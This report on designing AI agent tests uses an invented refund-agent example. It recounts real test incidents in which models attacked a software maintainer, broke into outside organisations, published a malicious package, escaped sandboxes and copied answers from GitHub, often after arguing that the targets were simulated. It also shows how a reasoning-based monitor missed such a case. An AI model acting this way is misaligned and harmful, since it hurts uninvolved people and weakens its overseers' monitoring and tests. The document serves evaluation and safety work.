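If the models had attacked mainly because they believed the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped most of the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues instead suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish the task. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all favouring a simulation. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model tested. In 90% of its answers, it treated an instruction file for an AI coding assistant as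 a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it cited the date on the clock, although the year shown, 2026, was correct.

The one-sidedness of these arguments is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was real, so any argument for a simulation led to a false conclusion, which made it easier to fault. A parallel test with a simulated target would show whether Mythos 5 argues just as badly that the target is real when that suits its task.

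With all 16 edits in place, the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn, and Mythos 5 answered "simulated" more often as its attack went on. But a judge model rated the new tool replies as evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and as evidence for a link in only one.

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. A further weakness of asking a model afterwards is that two reasonable questions can lead to different conclusions about what it believed.

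### How often models reasoned that services were real

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated security tasks to see how common such attacks are. They switched off the models' cybersecurity filters, so the rates don't apply to the public products. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it stated in its reasoning that the tool replies were fabricated.

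| Model | Attempted delivery | Stated that tool replies were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

In more than half of their runs, most models considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. Every model except GPT-6 Astra said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and many runs contained both statements. Mythos 5 had the highest attack rate but rarely called its tool replies fabricated, so stated disbelief in the tools can't explain most of its attacks. Astra's 32% attack rate is much harder to interpret, because Astra was right that the services were simulated and might act differently with real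 ones, though its attacks were still outside its instructions.

The newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but reasoned far more often about being in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better detection of tests.

They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real, because models also make this mistake on real systems. They cite a figure from OpenAI, which found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal use of agents. Suppose the shop's agent makes the mistake at the same rate, and overpays in 20% of the cases where it does and in no others. In 10,000 real refund requests, it would think nothing was real in 76 and overpay in about 15. The recommendation therefore seems right, but a failure rate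 from tests in which the agent often thinks nothing is real would greatly overestimate how often it will fail once deployed.

### Clues that survive real tools

Connecting real tools doesn't by itself stop a model from treating a task as a test. In the July incident, Mythos 5 called real people simulated even though it was using the real GitHub. The task was a security competition, in which invented companies and staged targets are normal, so the setting suggested a simulation whatever the tools returned. Realistic names don't solve the problem either. In the three models Abdelnabi and Salem studied, between 36% and 47% of the passages that showed evaluation awareness came from prompts with plausible names. The harmful request alone was often enough to trigger reasoning about whether the user was testing the model.

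The shop's test on its own server software can contain similar clues, such as a customer called Test User, a database in which every account was created on the same morning, an inbox with a single ticket, or a request for exactly the sum that the rules forbid, with nothing else to do. The shop can fill the database with a typical month of orders, replacing the personal details, and put the $250 request among routine tickets. It can also keep the test credentials in the software that connects to the payment service, where the model doesn't see them.

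The shop can find out whether the remaining clues matter by running two versions of the test that differ only in how artificial the names and records look. If the agent overpays more often in the artificial version, disbelief in the consequences probably has the stronger effect; if it overpays less often, suspicion of a safety test probably does. Equal rates are harder to interpret because the more natural version may still contain clues that nobody noticed. To check for such clues, the shop can compare how often the agent's reasoning shows the same kinds of suspicion in the test and in real customer logs. Some suspicion will appear in the real logs too, since real shops have customers with strange names and staff who place trial orders.

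## Keeping tests with real tools away from outsiders

Suppose the shop fills its test database with a month of real orders and replaces the customers' names but forgets to replace their email addresses. No money can move, but the agent's email tool works. After 300 runs of the same ticket, a real customer has received 300 messages about a refund she never requested, which couldn't happen in a context-mode test.

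In 2026, several tests with real tools reached people and companies that had no part in them, and some of the effects were much more serious. All were security tests, in which an agent has to break into simulated computers and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. To measure the most the models could do, the testers had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks in the public products. A refund agent is not told to attack anything, but most of the mistakes in these set-ups could also happen in its test.

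### Internet access left on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in the tests that led to the July incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute wanted the agents to be able to download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, for 122 runs in total. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI has found no resulting harm, partly because a human reviewer rejected the malicious code in the most serious case.

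According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. It didn't explain what they could do on the internet. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models, and acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider as models became more capable.

The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Resetting a sandbox after every run doesn't delete what an agent has put on the internet. The 9 runs out of 43 are therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this if each run started fresh.

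### An isolated environment that was online

In the other cases, the testers thought the agents were offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found three cases, covering six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers, supplied the environments. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion.

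Most of Anthropic's security tests run without an open connection, so the rate of six in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, doesn't measure the risk of giving a model one.

An OpenAI model also broke into a real website during a test by Irregular, because the target's invented name happened to match a real domain. A shared name also led to the most serious of Anthropic's three cases. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quotes Irregular's spokesperson describing the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed an error in setting up the isolation, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

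In the July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's models exploited vulnerabilities to get out of a restricted environment, so it was a breach of isolation rather than a wrong setting.

In July, Anthropic said its own cases were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In a later assessment, it also found serious fault with how the models reasoned and acted, but still concluded that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended.

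### What the testers could have checked

Each set-up depended on assumptions that somebody could have tested before the first run.

| Test | Assumption | What was true | Check before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Agents would use the internet only to get tools | Some used it against outsiders | List the downloads that the task needs, and block everything else |
| AISI | The agent could see a solution within the limits | In some runs, a faulty prompt suggested there was none | Have a person solve the task from the exact prompt |
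| Irregular | The environment was offline | It was online | Try to reach an outside address from inside, and start only if this fails |
| Irregular | The invented name belonged to nobody | It matched a real domain | Look up every invented name, or use a reserved one |
| AISI and Anthropic | Somebody would notice an agent going outside the task | AISI noticed after about three days, Anthropic after months | Trigger the alarm on purpose |

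The connection check would have taken minutes. Such a check has to run on the same machine as the agent and try every route the agent might use, since a blocked web browser doesn't prove that a software installer is blocked too. Reading the configuration file isn't enough, because it may describe the isolation somebody intended rather than the isolation actually in place.

The danger of giving an agent an unsolvable task is easy to miss. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, although some of its agents went outside the task even with the right instructions. The shop could make a similar mistake by requiring a colleague's approval for the $250 refund and then running the test with no colleague to give it. If the agent then started emailing addresses from the company directory, the test setup would be part of the cause.

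### A generated web at real addresses

A browser agent is harder to isolate because it has to visit websites to do its tasks. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* (November 2026) describes a system the Chrome team built that falls between the live web and full isolation. The team uses it to test auto browse, a Chrome feature in which an agent carries out tasks on websites.

A user might ask the agent to download a podcast episode from YouTube without giving an address. In the test, the agent works out the address and opens it in a real Chrome browser inside a sandbox. The sandbox intercepts the connection before it reaches the internet and sends it to a local program, which returns a generated site. Chrome would normally block this site because it checks each site's identity using a certificate. So the local program issues its own certificates, and Google configures the sandboxed browser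 to accept them.

Language models build the sites. One writes a specification, another writes the code, and others use the finished site through a browser and report faults. A person defines the tasks the site has to support. Every run starts from the same state.

Google first considered putting all the invented sites under one address of its own, which would have been simpler, but in its tests an obviously artificial address made the agent suspect it was being evaluated. With the redirection, the test still uses the real browser, and the agent still chooses where to go. Google can also plant an indirect prompt injection anywhere on a page, which it couldn't responsibly do on somebody else's website.

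A generated shop won't change its checkout overnight or lock an account after a suspicious payment, as a real one might, unless somebody thought to include that. No strangers write the reviews or answer the messages, and the agent can't reach a site that nobody generated. In this report's terms, the browser is real software in a sandbox, but each website is a simulated tool. So a failure in how the agent uses Chrome is good evidence of how it would behave in deployment, while a successful purchase in a generated shop is weaker evidence that it could buy from a real one.

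OpenAI has chosen a different compromise. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of indexed and stored web material. A test of how an agent researches products needs stored pages because they contain what real people wrote, with all its oddities. Stored pages presumably can't process an order, so a test of how the agent pays for products needs generated sites, which can, though their content is invented.

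The shop could use Google's redirection for its payment service. The harness would call the real address, and the sandbox would send the request to the test server, so the address would be the same in testing and deployment. But if the redirection failed, the request would go to the live service, so the shop would need a second barrier, such as a test credential that the live service rejects.

### Precautions for the refund test

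The first precaution is to block all outgoing connections except those the test needs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for organisations that run security tests on its unreleased models. By default, the only permitted connection is to the model, the key for that connection stays outside the sandbox, and the tester verifies the configuration before every evaluation. The refund agent's test servers can run inside the same closed network. Its email tool can deliver to a local mailbox, which would have kept the 300 messages from reaching the customer.

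Even a short list of permitted connections may be unsafe when testing the most capable models. OpenAI cut its list after the July incident but kept some services for logging and authentication. Its red-team agents, which search for weaknesses, then found that almost every one of these services had flaws that gave limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now puts several barriers around its training systems and has teams of its strongest models continuously try to get through them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A shop testing a refund agent hardly needs that much protection, but it should treat its logging service as a possible route to the internet.

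An invented name can cause trouble even if it belongs to nobody. In one of Anthropic's cases, the fictional documents mentioned a software package that didn't exist. Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name in a real public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it. The safest names are ones that nobody can register. The internet's naming rules reserve the endings `.test` and `.example` for such purposes, but `.test` is an obvious clue that this is a test. The shop can instead register an ordinary-looking domain and use it only inside the sandbox.

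Credentials should work only on the test servers, allow only what the task needs, and expire when the run ends. Then if one leaks into a log or onto a public page, a later agent can't use it. These limits don't cover accounts that an agent creates on outside services, which is another reason to block outside connections first.

A written scope lists the systems the agent may use, the people it may contact, and the actions it may take. Anthropic asks testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the agent has no access. If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but a claim of no access is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Instructions don't replace a barrier, since in the reruns of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked or prepared to attack despite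 an explicit instruction not to.

A long list of forbidden systems in the shop's prompt would also change the test, because the deployed agent doesn't receive one. The shop can give both the tested and deployed versions of the agent limits that make sense in ordinary work, such as contacting only the customer named on the ticket. It can give the complete scope to the people and software that monitor the run.

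That monitoring has to stop an action before it takes effect. When Anthropic's newer monitor detects an attempt to leave the test environment, it blocks the tool call, ends the run and alerts a person. In July, AISI had only its general security monitoring. Staff ended all the runs within about an hour of its alarm, but the agents had been active since 25 July.

A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can share the model's mistakes. When Anthropic tried a new set of monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A simple rule about network addresses doesn't have this weakness. The shop can test its monitor with a scripted model that makes one harmless but forbidden call. The shop should also count every run the monitor stops as an attempted violation.

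### A record of each run's configuration

A test environment can be faulty for months before anyone notices. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for companies that buy such tests, raises the question of whether an evaluator that discovers a fault three months later can tell a client if its runs used the faulty configuration. In August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other clients had been affected. Bloomberg later listed Google, too, among the companies with incidents in Irregular's tests.

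Anthropic's reviews show how hard the question is to answer afterwards. Anthropic first searched the runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, it found more transcripts with internet access that this search had missed, including a fourth case, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that were flagged. This turned up the same four cases and no others as serious.

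A record saved with each run would have made this much easier, as long as it included what the tester measured as well as what they intended. In Irregular's tests, the intended setting was "offline", so a search of intended settings would have found nothing wrong. For the refund agent, a useful record would include:

- the versions of the model, harness, tool servers and monitor, with the full system prompt;
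- the network rules, and the result of the connection check at the start and end of the run;
- an identifier for each credential, with its permissions and expiry time;
- the name of whoever approved the configuration, and what had changed since the last one.

With such records, the shop could list every affected run in minutes. It could also find the scores it has to withdraw, because an open connection can make a score invalid even when it harms no one. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report, mentions a test in which the model Kimi K3 got around its sandbox's restrictions and copied the answers from GitHub.

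### Behaviour that appears only with access

Isolating a test protects outsiders, but it can also hide what an agent would do to them. AISI regards the behaviour in its incident as exactly the kind it exists to uncover, and on an offline network the agent would have had no maintainer to deceive. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks hadn't warned of misconduct this severe. Bloomberg reports that Lahav, AISI and others in AI security think controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, may be the best way to test some models' hacking abilities.

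The people on the receiving end hadn't agreed to take part, however, and AISI says that in several cases the attempts failed only because people were vigilant. InfoCom reports on an open letter with 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories ask organisations to disconnect from the internet, by default, any model capable of cyberattacks. They accept that some will stay connected, and want those models' permissions to reflect how poorly anyone can predict their behaviour.

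The two sides are closer than this suggests. AISI now requires a justification for internet access in each evaluation. It paused its riskiest security tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that most of its evaluation work could resume around 1 October, with tighter network controls and live monitoring. The two sides still disagree only about how often an exception is worthwhile.

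The case for exceptions is weaker than the AISI incident suggests, for two reasons. First, an isolated network can still record that an agent tried to contact an outside address, so isolation mostly hides what the agent would have done next. A generated site at that address could let the run continue a little further. Second, researchers can study a behaviour offline once they know about it. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 case as a simulation, and the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The rate was roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but they took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate with real targets is uncertain.

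Live access therefore seems most useful for discovering failures that nobody has thought to simulate, and much less necessary for measuring them afterwards. A shop testing a refund agent can get some of that benefit without involving strangers. It can open its own account with the payment company, pay itself a few dollars, refund the money, and have employees play the customers from their own mailboxes. This would expose real delays or fraud checks. But employees who know about the test won't react like angry customers, so the shop can learn about those reactions only from simulated conversations or from its logs after release.

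## Choosing a test for a claim and combining the results

A shop may be able to use written tests, simulated tools, a sandbox and a small live account, but which it should choose depends on what it wants to claim. "The agent is safe with refunds" is too vague to test. It could mean that the model knows the rule, that the server blocks overpayments, or that mistakes are rare. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by government bodies, asks outside evaluators to define what they are measuring and what they are leaving out before they run any tests.

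### From the claim to the least test

For each of five claims about the refund agent, the table gives the simplest test that can support it.

| Claim | Least test that can support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model understands the $100 rule | Questions answered in words, with many amounts and wordings, including refunds that the rule allows | Wrong answers in clear cases, or answers that change when only the wording does |
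| The model chooses the right call | A fixed context with the deployed tool schemas, in two copies that differ only in the approval | A call for $250 without approval, or no such call with it |
| The agent resists planted instructions | Simulated tools that return the planted text to the deployed harness, over a whole task | A call that follows the planted text, even if a server would block it |
| The deployed system enforces its limits | Scripted calls through the deployed harness to the real server software, with the agent's own permissions | One forbidden change in the records |
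| Failures in use occur at a given rate | The complete agent on a random sample of real requests, then a count in live records after release | A measured rate whose confidence interval excludes the claimed one |

A test in a later row doesn't necessarily cover the claims in earlier rows. The fourth test needs no language model, so it can't support any claim about the model's choices. A full run that ends without an overpayment may not support such a claim either, because the server may have blocked the model's attempt to overpay.

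In the third row, a run counts only if the agent read the planted text, because an agent that gave up before opening the customer's message was never exposed to the attack. Even a good result covers only the kinds of attack that the tester tried.

The claims also differ in how much one failure matters. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) states that for agents "A single correct output, more than ever, proves nothing". A single wrong output, however, can refute a claim that allows no exceptions. For example, "The system enforces its limits" covers every call, so one forbidden payment refutes it, while a thousand refused calls only make it more credible. The tester can improve the evidence by trying different ways to cause the same overpayment, such as one large refund, several small ones, and a repeat after a timeout. One failure does not refute a claim about a failure rate unless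 the claimed rate is zero.

A rate measured before release is always a forecast, because customers' requests may change. OpenAI's deployment simulation predicted some rates well and missed one by a factor of 21, and only the count after release showed which predictions were accurate.

### The same 200 requests in both tests

To learn how much the realism of the environment affects results, a tester has to run the same scenarios in simulation and with real tools. Li and colleagues conclude from their survey of 40 agent-safety benchmarks that realism has a systematic effect. They contrast a benchmark with real tools in containers, where agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of risky tasks, with ToolEmu, which simulates its tools and where the figure was 23.9%. But the two benchmarks have different tasks, and the 23.9% is for ToolEmu's safest agent only.

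In this invented example, the shop draws 200 refund requests at random from last year's tickets and runs each one once in each test. In the context-mode test, it describes the request and the shop's rules to the model, which answers in words what it would do. In the protocol-level test, the deployed agent handles the same request on the shop's own server software in a sandbox. A failure is a refund forbidden by the rules that the model promises in the first test or the agent pays in the second.

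| | Protocol-level test fails | Protocol-level test passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-mode test fails | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Context-mode test passes | 17 | 175 | 192 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

The failure rate is 8/200, or 4%, in the context-mode test and 22/200, or 11%, in the protocol-level test. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the shop can use McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores the 180 requests on which the two tests agree, because they can't show which test finds more failures. That leaves 20 disagreements, 3 in one direction and 17 in the other. If the two failure rates were really equal, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

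p = 2 × (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.003

The numbers in brackets are the number of ways to pick 0, 1, 2 or 3 items out of 20. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 11.

The share of real failures that the simulated test caught is a better guide to how far to trust it than the p-value. It caught 5 of 22, or 23%, but with so few failures the confidence interval is wide, from about 10% to 43%.

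Part of the shortfall may be noise. An agent that overpays on a certain request in half its runs will often fail one test and pass the other, even if the tests are identical. The shop can measure this by running the protocol-level test again. If only 16 of the 22 requests fail again, even a perfect copy of the test would have caught about 16, so the simulated test's 5 should be compared with 16 rather than 22. McNemar's test already allows for this kind of noise, since noise would produce disagreements equally in both directions.

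The 3 requests that failed only in the context-mode test also need checking. The model may have promised $250 in its context-mode reply, but read the ticket correctly in the full run and passed it to a colleague. Or it may have tried to pay in the full run and the server's limit blocked the payment, in which case the model's fault is real and the limit hid it.

Of the 8 requests that failed the context-mode test, 5 also failed the full run, so a failure is a good reason to investigate. A pass is much less informative. Before the context-mode test, the shop would have put the probability of any one request failing the full run at 11%. Among the 192 requests that passed, 17 failed the full run, or 8.9%. A test like this can find faults, but it can't show that a system has none. Xiao and colleagues similarly write that finding no faults in tests for dishonest reports doesn't by itself justify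 deployment.

Another team's simulated test might catch 80% of the failures, or none. The team can find out only by running a paired sample of this kind, and repeating it after a large change to the agent.

### Using the cheap test as a filter

Once the shop has such figures, it can combine the two tests. Suppose it has 2,000 past requests and can afford 280 full runs. It gives all 2,000 to the context-mode test, and 80 fail. It then runs the full agent on those 80 and on a random 200 of the 1,920 that passed. If 50 of the first group fail and 18 of the second (9%), the estimated failure rate over all requests is

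(50 + 1,920 × 0.09) / 2,000 ≈ 11%

The shop has found 68 failures to study. If it had used all 280 runs on randomly chosen requests, it would have found about 31, so the filter roughly doubles the number of failures found for the same money.

The filter barely improves the estimate of the failure rate. The margin of error is about 4 points with or without it, because most of the failures are among the requests that passed the filter, and the shop has only 200 runs from which to estimate how many. A filter improves the estimate noticeably only when it catches most of the failures. A shop that ran only the 80 suspicious requests could not estimate the rate, because it would have no runs of the other 1,920.

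### Where the 14 extra failures come from

The protocol-level test found 14 more failures than the context-mode test, but the two tests differ in several ways. To estimate how much these differences contribute to the extra failures, the shop can add two intermediate arms, again with the same 200 requests and invented results. The minimal harness is a short loop that passes calls and replies back and forth without retrying calls, asking for approval or shortening the history.

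| Arm | Output | Tools | Harness | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Words | None | None | 8 |
| 2 | Tool calls | Simulated | Minimal | 14 |
| 3 | Tool calls | Real servers | Minimal | 15 |
| 4 | Tool calls | Real servers | Deployed | 22 |

From top to bottom, the change to tool calls adds 6 failures, the real servers add 1, and the deployed harness adds 7. The shop might conclude that it hardly needs real servers and could test its harness with simulated tools from now on.

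That conclusion could be badly wrong, because the size of each step depends on what the shop changed before it. The double refund after a timeout, for example, requires both a slow payment service and a harness that stops waiting. It doesn't happen with real servers and the minimal harness, which waits as long as necessary. It appears when the shop switches to the deployed harness, so the table lists it under the harness. If the shop had changed the harness first and the servers second, the table would have listed the same failure under the servers.

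A fifth arm, with simulated tools and the deployed harness, reveals how much this matters. Suppose it has 16 failures.

| | Minimal harness | Deployed harness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | 14 | 16 |
| Real servers | 15 | 22 |

The real servers add 1 failure under the minimal harness and 6 under the deployed one. The deployed harness adds 2 failures with simulated tools and 7 with real servers. Together, the two changes add 8 failures, of which 1 comes from the servers alone, 2 come from the harness alone, and 5 appear only with both. These 5 are an interaction, like the one between model and harness. Averaging over the two orders would attribute 3.5 failures to the servers and 4.5 to the harness, which is a fair split but hides the interaction, the more important finding. A test of the deployed harness with simulated tools would miss a net 6 of the 22 failures.

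The first step doesn't raise the same problem, since a model that only answers in words never calls a server. But that step also changes two things at once, because in arm 2 the model is asked to make calls and can continue over many rounds. Scoring only the next call in a fixed context would separate the effects of these two changes.

The totals of 14 and 15 failures might mean that one more request failed, or that 8 new ones failed while 7 others stopped failing, so the shop has to compare the arms request by request. The strength of the evidence for the step from 8 to 14 also depends on how individual requests changed. If 6 changed from pass to fail and none changed back, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03. If 9 changed from pass to fail and 3 from fail to pass, it gives 0.15. With 200 requests, the shop can show that the whole gap is real much more easily than it can show where the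 gap comes from. The extra arms are probably most useful for picking out failures whose trajectories are worth reading.

### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose the shop repairs its agent and then sees no failures in 300 full runs. After n independent runs without a failure, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. For 300 runs this gives the same 1% as before. The result is compatible with a rate of zero and also with a rate just under 1%, which could mean nearly 100 overpayments in 10,000 refund requests.

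Independence is the difficult part. Three hundred runs of one ticket are independent samples for that ticket but not for the shop's refunds as a whole, so the 1% applies only to that ticket.

Suppose 3% of real requests involve an earlier refund far down the list, and the agent always pays those refunds twice. The true failure rate is then at least 3%. The last column of the table gives the probability that the test includes no such request.

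| How the shop spends 300 runs | Upper bound on the rate in use, with no failures | Chance of missing the 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random requests, once each | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 30 random requests, 10 times each | 9.5% | 40% |
| 1 random request, 300 times | 95% | 97% |

The upper bounds are based on the number of different requests instead of the number of runs. This is safe however closely the repeats agree, because a request is never more likely to pass all ten of its runs than to pass any one of them. If the repeats vary a good deal, the bounds in the table are higher than they need to be, but we can't tell by how much from a test without any failures.

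The same reasoning applies when some runs fail. With k random requests and m runs of each, the variance of the estimated rate is

σ²_between / k + σ²_within / (k × m)

where the first variance is between requests and the second is between runs of the same request. If the shop can afford a fixed total of k × m runs, the second term stays the same, and more requests with fewer repeats make the first term smaller. For estimating a rate, one run of each request is the best choice.

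Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) nevertheless argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. It responds to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which it says treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers use five runs per task in their own studies, because an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to repair or restrict than one that fails unpredictably. The two approaches are compatible, since the shop needs many different requests to estimate how often it will lose money and some repeats to learn whether it can predict when.

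A separate report, NIST AI 800-3, accounts for both kinds of variation with generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression that can also estimate how difficult each test item is. NIST tried this method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. This kind of regression could help the shop analyze the 22 failures in its first test, but it would have little variation to analyze after 300 runs without a failure.

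A clean result also means less if the shop used the same requests to guide its repairs. After fixing the 22 failures, it could rerun the original 200 requests, see no failures, and calculate an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate. That bound would be worthless because the shop had adjusted the agent until those requests passed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failing to keep separate data for tuning and for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in eliciting a model's abilities. The shop should keep the old requests to check that the repairs still work, and draw new ones to estimate the failure rate.

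### One score or several

A manager who has to approve the release may want a single number. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes an index that gives an agent four scores from 0 to 100, for its behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and other context, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's control over it. The index combines them with a geometric mean, which a low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. With scores of 95, 95, 95 and 20, the ordinary average is 76 and the geometric mean is 64.

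A 64 still hides the 20, and Bousetouane evidently sees this problem. He adds a list of faults, such as a critical safety failure, that keep the total below the threshold for release whatever the other scores are. Missing evidence has the same effect. These two rules are sensible, and they do most of the useful work. Once they are in place, the average adds little, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell which claim failed. (Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai and presents the index as part of its testing software.)

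The refund agent's owner could instead list the five claims and mark each as supported, refuted or untested. A good result on one claim should never make up for a bad result on another. If the server lets a $250 refund through, the money is lost even if the model answered every question about the $100 rule correctly.

### What a report has to state

Readers need to know the set-up to make much sense of any of these results. The draft NIST AI 800-2 is one attempt to standardise how testers run and report such evaluations. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft appeared on 30 January 2026 and offers voluntary practices for testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks, from setting objectives and running the tests to analysing and reporting the results.

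According to the Princeton researchers' public comment, the draft calls for testers to document their settings, consider publishing results for single items as well as totals, and qualify their claims. It lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Box Commons, which promotes independent certification of agents, adds in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that the settings in the draft include the harness, limits on tokens, time and cost, and the conditions for stopping an open-ended task.

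For a comparison between context-mode and protocol-level tests, a report needs at least the following.

| Item | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, provider, sampling and reasoning settings, and any safety filters switched off | Two providers may serve the same model with different abilities |
| Harness | Version, full instructions, limits and stopping rule | Readers credit the model with the harness's effect |
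| Tools | Schemas and server versions | A supplier's update looks like a change in the agent |
| Simulated parts | Every simulated tool, user or website, and what produced its replies | "Realistic" may mean a real browser with invented websites |
| Permissions | The account's rights, network access and approval rules | "No overpayments" may mean that the agent couldn't pay |
| Scoring | The definition of failure, the treatment of blocked attempts, and human checks on any judge model | Attempts that the server blocked disappear from the count |
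| Repetitions | The number of different scenarios, how the tester chose them, the runs of each, and the confidence interval | Readers take 300 runs of one ticket for 300 tickets |

Existing standards each cover part of this. The international network asks in its guide for model details, the test code version and complete logs. It leaves agent tests outside the guide's scope but says that many of the practices apply to them. Li and colleagues propose eight minimum items for new agent-safety benchmarks, including the agent's authority, the type of environment, the severity of harm, and how often the agent refuses harmless tasks. The model version and the harness aren't among them, presumably because the list is for people who publish benchmarks, not those who test a product. A single label for the environment is also too coarse for a test that mixes real and simulated parts, so the tester should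 go through the tools one by one.

Xiao and colleagues ask testers to report inconclusive cases separately and to state the denominator of every rate. If 12 of the shop's 200 runs had crashed, counting them as passes would have inflated the agent's pass rate, and silently omitting them would have hidden a possible fault in the harness.

Full logs are worth keeping even when nobody plans to publish them, because they can be used to identify the kinds of errors a model makes, which final success rates alone can't. When the Princeton researchers had a language model check transcripts from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation for every model.

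Some details should stay out of a public report. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from a Canadian government department, recommends being open by default, including about the tester's ties to the developer. But it advises testers to send working attacks only to those who can fix the problem, and to hold back part of the test data so that future models can't train on it. The shop, for example, can publish how often a manipulative message led to an overpayment but leave out the message itself.

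In the invented example, the shop could then claim that its agent, in a named version and harness, overpaid on 22 of 200 requests (11%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 16%) drawn at random from last year's tickets. It would add that each request ran once, on the shop's own server software, with a simulated customer and test payments. The same report should list the 4% from the written test on a separate line, as the share of requests in which the model said it would break the rule.
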